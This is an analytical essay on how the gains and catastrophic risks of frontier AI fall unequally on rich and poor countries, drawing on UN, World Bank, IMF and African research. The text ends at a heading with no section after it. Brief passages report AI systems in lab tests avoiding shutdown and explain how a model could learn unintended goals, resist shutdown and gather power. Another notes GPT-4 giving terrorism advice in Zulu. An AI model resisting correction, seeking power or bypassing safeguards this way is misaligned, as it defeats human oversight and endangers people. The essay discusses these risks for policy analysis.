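# Unequal distribution of benefits and risks from frontier AI between rich and poor countries

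## The argument in outline

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the firms that build them. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading systems, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess the technology. The panel also found that the wealth from AI is highly concentrated. The dangers may be spread much more widely. If an advanced system escaped its operators' control, or helped someone release a new pathogen, people could die in countries that had earned almost nothing from AI and had no part in the decision to build it.

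Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI firm Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the same session that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Wagner's country is among the poorest in the world and builds none of the frontier AI that Amodei and Altman sell, but if Amodei is right, its people are also at risk.

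An argument from this imbalance to a conclusion about what people should do has five steps:

1. Most of the gains from frontier AI go to wealthy firms and states.
2. Its catastrophic risks fall on everyone.
3. Most of the people exposed to those risks have no say over them.
4. This is unjust.
5. So people focused on the global poor should make reducing AI risk a priority.

### Facts, a moral claim and a conclusion about action

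Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact, and evidence could overturn any of them.

The claim about gains has a good deal of support. Firms need compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), and few countries have much of it. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the UN's development agency, UNDP, describes benefits gathering in the better-placed countries while disruption falls elsewhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, explained in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". But step 1 is about shares, and a country can take a tiny share of an enormous gain and still end up far better off. Step 1 is therefore compatible with the World Bank's August 2026 forecast, reported by The Straits Times, that AI could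 give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on gaps in power, connectivity and skills.

Step 2 is that everyone is exposed, though not necessarily equally. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". Human extinction would spare no country. Smaller disasters might well be worse in some places, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. If that is also true of catastrophes, step 2 understates the problem.

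Some people also deny that there is much risk to distribute. US President Donald Trump has called AI risk a "hoax". Bengio says in Capital FM that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This claim gives no probability, so someone who thinks the probability is negligible can agree with it. If Trump is right, there is no risk for step 2 to apply to, and the argument is only a complaint about money and influence.

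Step 3 is partly a claim about states. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were missing from all seven prominent AI governance initiatives it counted. But the UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. A New Zealander may have little more influence over a laboratory in San Francisco than a Malawian does. Poor countries are therefore not alone in lacking power over frontier AI, but they also receive a small share of the gains.

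Step 4 is a moral claim, so data about revenue or treaties cannot settle it. Many unequal arrangements are not unjust, and people routinely expose one another to danger. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to be exposed to risk by others would have entirely implausible consequences, since modern societies depend on technologies that endanger somebody. Anyone who asserts step 4 needs to explain why building frontier AI is worse than an accepted risk such as driving a car past a school.

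Step 5 is about what to do, and it does not follow from step 4. It needs more premises, at least these:

- Money and work spent on AI risk actually lower the risk.
- They help the poor more than the same money and work would in direct aid (vaccines, malaria nets, cash), or else injustice gives a reason to act that does not depend on this comparison.
- Lowering the risk is the right response to the injustice, as against compensating the people who bear it or giving them a vote.
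- The job falls to people who work for the global poor, and not only to the firms and governments that create the risk.

Someone could accept that the imbalance is a grave injustice and still reject any of these. Reducing AI risk could also deserve priority purely because the danger is large, even if step 4 were false. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, nobody would be wronging anybody, but a charity for the global poor might still have an excellent reason to help pay for deflecting it. So a defender of the argument has to show what the injustice adds to the case for priority. "Priority" could mean that reducing AI risk comes ahead of direct aid, or only that it deserves a place beside it.

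### Three complaints

People who object to the imbalance usually object to several things at once. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the UN's annual debate in 2026, in which 128 delegations spoke about AI. He said many of them asked who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN advisory body, also combines objections. As quoted by IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, it says AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Being subjected to those impacts and having no say in them are separate complaints, and neither is about who gets the money.

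It is worth pulling three complaints apart.

One argument is that poor countries get an unfair share of the benefits. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that luck gives people radically unequal life chances, that this is unfair, and that the way the benefits of advanced technology spread can reduce or worsen this unfairness. This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous.

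Another is that AI developers expose people to danger without their consent. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for activity that exposes others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd and misses has still imposed a risk on the people in it.

The remaining complaint is exclusion from decisions. It rests on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a related distinction between the justice of procedures (who has influence) and the justice of outcomes (who gets the benefits and burdens), and leaves open whether fairer influence would produce fairer outcomes.

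Each complaint can hold without the others. Suppose a town builds a dam on a river that it shares with a village.

- If the dam burst, the water would flood only the town. The village has its proper number of votes on the river council, but the council gives nearly all the electricity to the town. The villagers can complain about their share of the benefits and about nothing else.
- Now put the village directly below the dam, give it half the electricity and let it keep its votes. It votes against the dam and loses. The villagers have a good share of the benefits and they had a say, but they live under a wall of water that they never agreed to.
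- Finally, let the dam threaten only the town again, and let the village have half the electricity, but suppose the town's engineers settled all this without asking anyone in the village. The villagers have done rather well. Their complaint is that nobody consulted them.

The case of the outvoted village matters most for AI because people can easily confuse consent, which includes the power to refuse, with having a say, which means taking part in a decision that may still go against you. A world body could conceivably give every country a say over frontier AI, but no workable institution could give every person on Earth a veto.

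The complaints also call for different remedies. Benefit sharing means passing access to AI, or money earned from it, to countries that do not build it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) made an early proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would pool money from member states and development programmes to acquire or develop AI systems for people whom the market serves badly. This would answer the complaint about benefits but would not by itself reduce exposure to risks. Halting frontier development would reduce exposure but might leave fewer benefits to share.

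*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) sorts the people whom a risk concerns into the roles of risk-exposed, beneficiary and decision-maker. One person can hold several roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. The head of a frontier AI firm holds all three, since a global catastrophe could kill him too. A farmer in eastern Congo may hold only the role of the risk-exposed. AI differs in this respect from the export of toxic waste, where the people who decide and profit can keep well away from the poison. Since the head of the AI firm is also exposed, the farmer's grievance is that he gets little besides the risk, rather than that others have escaped it.

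### Poor countries and the global poor

"Poor countries" here means the low-income and lower-middle-income groups in the World Bank's classification. The bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person and revises the list every July. For its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, the World Bank used these bands, based on income in 2024:

| Group | Income per person |
| --- | --- |
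| Low | $1,135 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 |
| High | more than $13,935 |

A country can move into a higher income group without any change in people's lives. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because new census results cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised income per head. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* reports that less than a tenth of the world's population now lives in low-income countries. It also notes that a national average does not show how income is distributed within a country.

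The argument's claims about gains and influence are mostly about states and firms, but its conclusion is about poor people, many of whom live in countries outside the two lowest groups. A deal that enriched a poor country's government or software industry could improve the national figures without making its poorest citizens better off.

Many sources instead use the term "Global South", a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It includes Brazil, an upper-middle-income power, and India, which has far more influence in world affairs than most other lower-middle-income countries. A finding about the Global South may therefore not be true of a low-income country such as Chad.

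### Kinds of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on a global scale. An existential risk is the extreme case: the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic without being existential. The main ways in which AI might bring about a catastrophe are these:

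- Loss of control. An AI system pursues ends that its operators did not intend, and nobody is able to correct it or shut it down. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, though a laboratory test is a long way from a catastrophe.
- Misuse for biological or cyber attack. Somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon, or to break into the computers behind power grids, hospitals or banks. The panel notes that one model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, and attackers can use such a skill as readily as defenders.
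- War between states. Governments racing for AI may come to fear a rival's lead so much that they fight over it, or AI may make a war that starts for other reasons far more destructive.

Speakers at the Security Council also warned that AI could concentrate power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That risk belongs on the list if rule by those few would be bad enough and last long enough.

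Who would be to blame for a catastrophe depends on what kind it is. If a firm loses control of its own system, the firm imposed the risk. In a biological attack the attacker shares the blame, and in a war most of the blame may lie with governments. The argument that building frontier AI wrongs the poor is therefore simplest when the catastrophe is a loss of control.

### Four views

People who agree that the imbalance exists still disagree about what to do:

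- Prevent catastrophe for the poor's sake: people in poor countries have as much to lose as anyone and less protection, so making AI safe is work on their behalf. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* includes more damaging armed conflict and loss of life "possibly up to human extinction" among its reasons.
- Spread AI faster: the greater danger for poor countries is to miss the technology, which leaders of the BRICS group of emerging powers described in September 2026 as an "immense opportunity" for growth, according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026).
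- Attend to present injustice first: AI already harms workers and leaves poorer countries dependent on foreign systems, the concern of *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), and these harms should come before speculative ones.
- Keep funding direct aid: vaccines, nets and cash help people now in ways that donors can measure, and nobody can yet show the same for spending on AI risk.

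These views differ in which step of the argument they reject. A defender of direct aid can accept that the imbalance is unjust and reject only the conclusion. Someone who puts present injustice first may hold that the imbalance would be unjust even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. People can also want AI to spread without thinking it is safe. At the BRICS summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for external checks on AI companies and said in the same speech that the technology could help reduce poverty and inequality.

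## The view that preventing AI catastrophe serves the poor

People who think that preventing AI catastrophe serves the poor point to the fact that a war or an epidemic does more damage where the state is weak and people have no savings. They add that poor countries will feel the effects of frontier AI whether or not they help to build it. The fullest statement of this view is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which CIGI, a Canadian think tank, published in December 2024. Its two lead authors are Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA fellow.

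They and their three co-authors use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They give six reasons for concern.

### The six reasons

The economic reason is that AI could replace the cheap labour many developing countries have relied on for growth, in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If AI can do this work, firms in rich countries will bring it home and automate it. The authors expect online office work to go first and manual work to follow as robots improve. The countries that lost the work would then lose export income, and the profits would go to the countries that own the AI. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but the authors think poorer ones are more exposed because low-cost labour has long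 been their main advantage in trade. This could happen even if AI worked exactly as its makers hope, so research on keeping AI under control would do little to prevent it.

AI could also make wars more frequent and deadlier. A government that sends machines to fight loses fewer soldiers, so it faces less political opposition to starting a war. Autonomous weapons could let a small group mount an attack that once needed an army, and a highly capable system might guide someone through designing a biological weapon. Poorer regions are more exposed because they already have more wars. According to the paper, there were around 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups there in 2017.

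One objection is that a militia in a poor country has neither the experts nor the compute for such weapons. The authors answer that foreign sponsors will supply them, as they supply drones now, and that prices will fall. *Priorities for Africa*, a brief by Tombe and Kilungu for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, offers some support for this. Ethiopia used Turkish drones against rebels in Tigray in 2020, Mali used the same model against separatists in 2024, and both sides in Sudan's civil war are using drones against each other and against civilians. The Turkish drones are only semi-autonomous and far from frontier AI, but they show that an army can import a weapon its country could not have invented.

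The next reason is the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. A dictator needs many people to watch, censor and sometimes shoot the population, and some of them may refuse. AI agents could monitor dissidents indefinitely, and armed machines might be less likely than soldiers to disobey out of conscience or to stage a coup. According to the paper, developing countries are more exposed because many have recent histories of dictatorship, and because their courts, privacy laws and civil society groups are often too weak to resist. Tombe and Kilungu describe an early case. During protests against a Kenyan tax bill in 2024, networks of pro-government accounts spread AI-generated images implying that Russia was behind the demonstrators. But developers on the protesters' side built a chatbot that went through the bill clause by clause, and activists used AI translation to reach people in Kenya's many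 languages. So far, the Kenyan case does not show that AI favours the state, but the paper is concerned with later systems that could replace police officers and soldiers.

Of the reasons given, manipulation has the thinnest evidence that poorer countries are more exposed. A system that knows a person's history and talks like a friend could plausibly change what they believe without their noticing, whether or not its makers intended this. To show that poorer countries are more vulnerable, the authors cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. The authors expect the same of many other developing countries. But the paper leaves China out of the Global South, and the World Bank classes Brazil and South Africa as upper-middle-income countries. Only India, a lower-middle-income country, is in the bank's two lowest income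 groups. The authors also argue that people with less schooling are easier to mislead. The study they cite was about scientific misinformation, and they claim only that the same "could largely be true" of manipulation by AI.

The paper argues that AI will spread Western cultural norms. Models learn from internet text that over-represents some parts of the world, and developers then adjust them with human ratings or written principles, which carry the values of whoever did the rating or writing. The authors cite a study that found much more secular values in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo than in its predecessor GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. If governments and businesses everywhere adopt such systems, people will have to live with someone else's assumptions. A Rwandan state attorney, writing in The New Times, imagines a West African family being refused a loan for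 a funeral because a credit system trained on Western habits classes them as irresponsible. The authors doubt that retraining models on local data would help much, because they think it leaves the deeper assumptions in place. They do not test this, though an experiment could probably settle it. Cultural subordination would be a serious loss, but not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or ruin.

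The remaining reason is the risk that AI escapes human control. Developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot specify that behaviour exactly, and human raters sometimes reward the wrong thing, so the system may learn a goal that nobody intended. This has already happened on a small scale, for instance when a program won a game by exploiting glitches. A system can reach most large goals more easily if it has plenty of resources and nobody can switch it off, so a sufficiently capable one might resist shutdown, gather power and, in the worst case, kill everyone. The authors say that mass deaths in the Global South would be "particularly unjust" if they came from technology that mainly benefits the Global North, and that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many Global South communities. They do not claim that poorer countries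 are more exposed to this risk.

### Which reasons depend on inequality

If all countries were equally rich, peaceful, well governed and culturally influential, the economic and cultural reasons would mostly disappear. No country would depend on selling cheap labour to another, and no culture would dominate the training data. AI could still make war, dictatorship and manipulation worse, but these would threaten all countries equally. The danger of AI escaping control would be as large as it is now.

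Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, reach a similar view about control on technical grounds. They argue that no kind of misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people did not intend) is peculiar to Africa, because the mathematics of training is the same everywhere, African developers use the same model designs, and African data records part of the same range of human behaviour. A model that exploits loopholes in its reward will do so as readily in Lagos as in London. African conditions can, however, bring out a fault that tests elsewhere missed. For example, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, report that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

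This makes the six reasons hard to use together. Those specific to poor countries mostly concern AI that does what its owner wants, when the owner is a warlord, a dictator or a foreign company. They support arms control, privacy law or benefit sharing. The reason that involves extinction applies equally to rich and poor countries, so a Malawian has more reason than a Dane to want AI kept under control only if disasters short of extinction would hit Malawi harder.

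Some of the remedies even conflict. The paper notes in passing that machines would make good enforcers only if a dictator could control them. So research that makes AI reliably obedient would lower the risk of losing control of it but also give a dictator better enforcers. The authors can reply that they want more than technical research. They also want developing countries to influence what the companies build, and that pressure could cover surveillance and weapons as well as control.

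The paper also gives no probability for any of the six dangers. An earlier ILINA paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), states openly that it leaves the argument for catastrophe to other writers and assumes the reader finds it plausible. Someone who thinks AI will never escape control will find little here to change their mind, though they could still accept the points about jobs, war and dictatorship.

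### What other researchers have added

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, warn that advanced AI systems could cause devastation or even human extinction "long before their promised benefits are realized". This challenges the view that poor countries should accept the risk for the sake of growth, because the growth might never come.

Ireri and colleagues change what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic has used a similar threshold. Kenya's annual output is about $130 billion, so a disaster could wreck its economy without reaching the financial threshold. They instead propose a financial threshold of 5 percent of a country's GDP, about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, and keep the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Harm on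 this scale is much more plausible than extinction, so the view is easier to defend. But a failure that ruins one small country is not a global catastrophe, and that country might be able to prevent it with better local testing and backup systems, whatever AI companies in San Francisco do.

African researchers who work on AI safety differ in how much priority they give to catastrophe. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports a call for governments to deal with safety alongside the use of AI for development. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), the Rwandan attorney Orembo questions the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is. He thinks it dangerous for developing countries to wait until they are "ready" before joining the debate, but he wants them to confront present exclusion before threats to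 humanity's future. The ILINA Program focuses much more on extinction. In its call for research fellows, *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asks for work on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk from AI.

### The objection that poor countries have more urgent problems

A government that cannot staff its clinics may reasonably ask why it should spend anything on a danger that might never arrive. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* acknowledges that expertise and money are scarce in these countries "while other priorities are endless", but argues that this scarcity is a reason to act early, by trying to influence AI while companies are still building it. Once highly capable AI is available online, a poor country will have few defences, because its people can get round a ban with a virtual private network and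 the data centres that run the models may be abroad.

The proposed measures are also cheap: expert study groups, policies that pay special attention to highly capable AI, and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo propose cutting the cost further by setting up one regional task force through the Africa AI Council, a new body for coordinating AI strategy, so that each country doesn't have to wait a year or two to build its own capacity.

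Some writers deny that there is a trade-off. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that development depends on safety. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4 percent of a year's GDP. They also cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which spread because people trusted its security. These examples are good reasons for a government to spend money on computer security, but they don't show whether it should spend anything on preventing human extinction.

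The reply about acting early is better, and it shows that a government should do something, because a study group and a few diplomats will take little money away from vaccinating children. But it doesn't show how high AI should rank among a government's priorities, because nobody has estimated how much a study group in Lilongwe would reduce the danger. If the companies ignore pressure from poor countries, acting early achieves no more than acting late. Specialists' time may also be scarcer than money. In a country with only a handful of AI specialists, each one who works on loss of control is unavailable to check the software that a hospital is about to buy.

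### From governments to donors

The paper appeals to everyone who cares about people in the Global South, but its recommendations are first for governments, then for researchers and civil society. It does not mention donors, to whom the same reasons apply differently.

A government can appoint a study group without interrupting its vaccination programme, since its diplomats would not be vaccinating people otherwise. A donor, however, could spend the same dollar on AI policy research or on part of a malaria net, and so needs to know that the research does more good. That requires comparing the cost per life saved, which was not necessary for the paper's argument.

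Donors can also spend their money anywhere. Those worried about AI escaping control might help Malawians most by paying a researcher in California. The case for funding people who know Malawi is stronger if donors worry more about surveillance or war. A government can act on both worries at home and abroad, but a donor with a fixed budget has to choose which to address.

Appeals to donors have not always relied on the vulnerability of the poor. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a crowdfunding appeal, seeks money for a $12,000 stipend for each fellow. It argues that talented Africans could go on to do high-impact work on existential risk, which would be a good reason to fund them even if Africa were no more exposed than Europe. Some development money already goes to AI safety. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) reports that Canada's International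 Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry support a new centre at the University of Cape Town. The centre aims to bring African priorities into global discussions of AI safety, so a donor who cares only about preventing extinction might prefer to fund something else.

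## The view that poor countries have the most to gain from AI

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, thinks "whether AI will one day doom humanity" is a question for rich countries to worry about, not poor ones. He fears that developing countries will be late to another technological revolution. In his foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), he notes that Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. The report calls AI a "historic opportunity" for the 6.8 billion people of low- and middle-income countries. Those countries include Brazil and Thailand as well as Malawi, so an average for all of them can be a poor guide to the poorest.

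### Expertise where there is little of it

The bank's case starts from a shortage of trained people. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools have about 40 pupils per teacher in low-income countries and about 15 in high-income countries. In the two lowest country income groups, nearly 90 percent of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Few of these workers can hire an accountant or ask an agronomist what is wrong with a crop.

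Training more experts can take generations. Computers and the internet could pass along an expert's advice, but the bank's economists think AI can supply some of the advice itself. It might do the parts of a job that need the most expertise, so that people with less training can do the rest. A nurse with an AI tool could screen medical images that now wait for a specialist. A teacher could use one to plan lessons for pupils at different levels, and a shopkeeper could ask for advice on stock through a messaging app. Workers may not always welcome this, because wages in a job will fall if more people become able to do it and demand for it does not grow.

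Some field trials have gone well, including one of AI weather forecasts for farmers in Telangana, India, but the bank admits that firm evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

Much of this has little to do with frontier AI. The bank recommends that governments start with predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or assigns scores from data, and use it in back offices before offering chatbots to the public. Kenya's courts, for example, match cases with mediators using an algorithm whose usefulness doesn't depend on new frontier models.

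### Adopting and adapting before building

The bank says a country can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions, or advance the technology by building its own frontier models. It advises nearly all developing countries to adopt and adapt now and to leave frontier models for later, if ever, mainly because of the cost of building them. The bank projects that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will have capital spending of about $775 billion in 2026, which is more than Argentina produces in a year.

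History gives some support to this advice. The countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers were not always the ones that invented them. Lower-income countries took up the steam engine about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. AI is spreading faster than any of these. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

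Countries that adopt AI later also pay less for the same level of ability. In late 2022 it cost about $20 to process a million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) with a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. Two years later it cost seven cents. The newest models, however, cost much more.

AI tools often fail when adopted unchanged. A medical AI in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from data from rich countries. A tool that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training data. To fix such problems, local developers can connect a commercial chatbot to local documents, or download an open model, whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further on local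 data. The bank especially favors "small AI", meaning models that are compact or do one narrow task, some of which run on a phone without an internet connection.

The weakness of this strategy is that it depends on others to keep building the models. Developers usually make small models from large ones, and the bank's own data show that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A Kenyan company can keep a model it has already downloaded, but later ones may be available only for rent. The bank suggests buying from several countries and making sure that one supplier's product can replace another's, but it concedes that products from different suppliers may not work together.

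### What the figures measure

The fast spread of ChatGPT looks less impressive when one asks what share of people use it. The bank gives these averages for April 2025:

| Income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

These are percentages of internet users. A smaller share of people are online in poor countries, so the gap between whole populations is wider still. The figures also cover only one product and are now eighteen months old. They are consistent with middle-income countries supplying half of ChatGPT's early traffic, because even a small share of those countries' large populations is many people.

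The bank also compares how AI could affect jobs. It estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Using an index of occupations' exposure to generative AI, the bank treats jobs with high exposure as open to automation and those with medium exposure as jobs that AI could help people do better. The second group makes up 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies and 18.7 percent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Developing countries therefore appear to have a much smaller share of jobs at risk of automation than high-income countries, and almost as large a share that AI could improve.

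"Open to automation" describes what the technology could do, not how many workers employers will dismiss. The percentages also depend on the threshold researchers set for counting an occupation as exposed. The bank counts about a quarter of all occupations as exposed to any degree, and researchers who count half get higher shares. In his foreword, Indermit Gill puts the share of jobs open to automation in high-income economies at more than a third, but the figure in the body of the report is 14.2 percent.

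Few jobs in developing countries are exposed to AI because more people there work with their hands. That protects them for now, but the exposed jobs include those in call centres, software and finance, which provide a growing share of middle-class employment. Abungu and colleagues fear that AI could close this route out of poverty, and Indermit Gill himself warns of the same thing. One large online freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. Other studies have found no effect on outsourcing, or reasons to expect it to grow.

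### How much growth

Indermit Gill writes that developing economies generally have more to gain from AI than richer ones, and less to fear. The World Bank's growth estimates do not support the claim about gains. If adoption continues on its present course and people keep doing the same kinds of jobs, the bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. Slower adoption, which governments could address, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

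In the bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (what an economy can sustain) from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies during the 2020s, and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing countries. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly than without AI. Over ten years, the extra 0.8 points a year would make their output about 8 percent larger, roughly what they gain from two years of growth without AI. When the bank talks of doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century, it must therefore mean bringing expertise to people who lack it, because the growth it forecasts is far less than a century's worth.

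The claim that poor countries have the most to gain from AI is more plausible if it is about services. A Danish patient already has a radiologist, whom AI might make quicker, whereas a patient in rural Malawi might get a scan read for the first time. This could save her life while adding little to national output.

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates AI's effect on sub-Saharan Africa's GDP from the exposure of jobs to AI and different assumptions about adoption. At current levels of preparedness, it estimates that AI will add only 0.2 percent to the region's GDP over the next decade, which IMF economists call "little more than a rounding error" (Global Issues, *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI*, 2026). With better electricity supply, internet access and digital skills, the gain could be about 4 percent,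 or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year (Reuters, *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve*, 2026).

The IMF's larger figure is twenty times the smaller one, and the difference comes from things poor countries have been trying to get for decades, such as electricity and schooling. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and almost nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Investing in power and schooling is good advice whether or not AI delivers the benefits expected of it. But if a government has failed to electrify its schools because it lacks money or competence, it will not gain either just from the prospect of AI.

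Dario Amodei expects far more. According to Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), he projected in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person within a decade. A country at the top of the World Bank's low-income band would have to quadruple its income per person just to enter the upper-middle-income group, and China is well above the bottom of that group. Even quadrupling income in ten years takes growth of about 15 percent a year, while the IMF's better scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

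The forecasts differ so much mainly because they assume AI with different capabilities. The World Bank declines to predict whether or when AI will match human thinking across the board, and its jobs figures cover tasks that people already do. Its advice on adopting and adapting AI would make sense even if the technology stopped improving. The IMF's estimates depend on how widely African firms take up AI, and do not require a leap in what it can do. Amodei has in mind much stronger systems that speed up science, and he guesses they could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. As Barkett notes, he hedges a good deal, and he lists things that would still hold such systems back, including the speed of the physical world, the need for data and constraints from humans. These limits seem likely to matter most in poor countries, where a malaria vaccine designed by AI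 would still need clinical trials and cold storage.

Stronger AI would also undermine some of the World Bank's reassurance. Farmers and builders are safe from automation as long as AI mostly does desk work. The bank accepts that smarter robots could make cheap labour less of an advantage in manufacturing, and systems as capable as Amodei imagines might well build such robots. His forecast therefore implies both larger possible gains and larger risks for poor countries than the bank's does. If he is right, they would also lose much more from any delay to frontier AI.

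### Beneficiaries who take no part in deciding

Barkett compares Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter essay that Sam Altman published a few weeks earlier. He treats both as examples of what scholars of science call a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a desirable future that powerful institutions promote in public until it no longer looks like one possibility among several. His objection to Amodei's essay is that it promotes such a vision, not that its predictions are false.

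Barkett finds that the most prominent beneficiaries in both essays are people in the developing world who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian rule. They have no part in deciding what AI should be or which risks are acceptable. Barkett thinks that invoking them also shifts the burden of proof, because anyone who wants to slow AI down must then answer for the people who will stay sick and poor. On his reading, Altman and Amodei leave out the possibility of developing AI at another pace or under other institutions, rather than arguing against it.

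His evidence is a close reading of two essays, which he acknowledges cannot show how readers respond to them. He also cites research suggesting that people in the Global South put more weight on precaution and local control than the engineers do. People can trust a technology and still want a say in it, so this research does not necessarily contradict the higher trust in AI that Abungu and colleagues reported from some developing countries.

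The best reply to Barkett is that people can benefit from something they were never consulted about. A measles vaccine protects a child just as well if no one asked her village what the laboratory should work on. Barkett could accept this. He denies only that Altman's and Amodei's visions can stand in for a wider public debate, and he writes that his point is not that they are wrong about what AI will mean.

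The reply is a good answer to the claim that benefits designed elsewhere must be bogus, but consultation can affect whether the benefit arrives at all. The Nigerian medical tool might have recommended fewer tests if its makers had worked with Nigerian doctors from the start. The vaccine also differs from frontier AI because the child's parents can refuse it. If an AI system could escape control and kill people everywhere, a village that turned down every AI product would still be exposed. A promise of higher incomes would not show that the villagers had accepted that danger.

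Barkett's objection is weaker against the World Bank. Its report is addressed to the governments of developing countries, which can ignore the advice, and officials from India, Morocco and Nigeria sat on its advisory panel. But the advice is mostly about how to use AI that companies elsewhere have built. A ministry in Abuja can adopt a chatbot and later drop it, but it can't decide whether OpenAI trains a more powerful one.

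## The view that catastrophe talk diverts attention from present injustice

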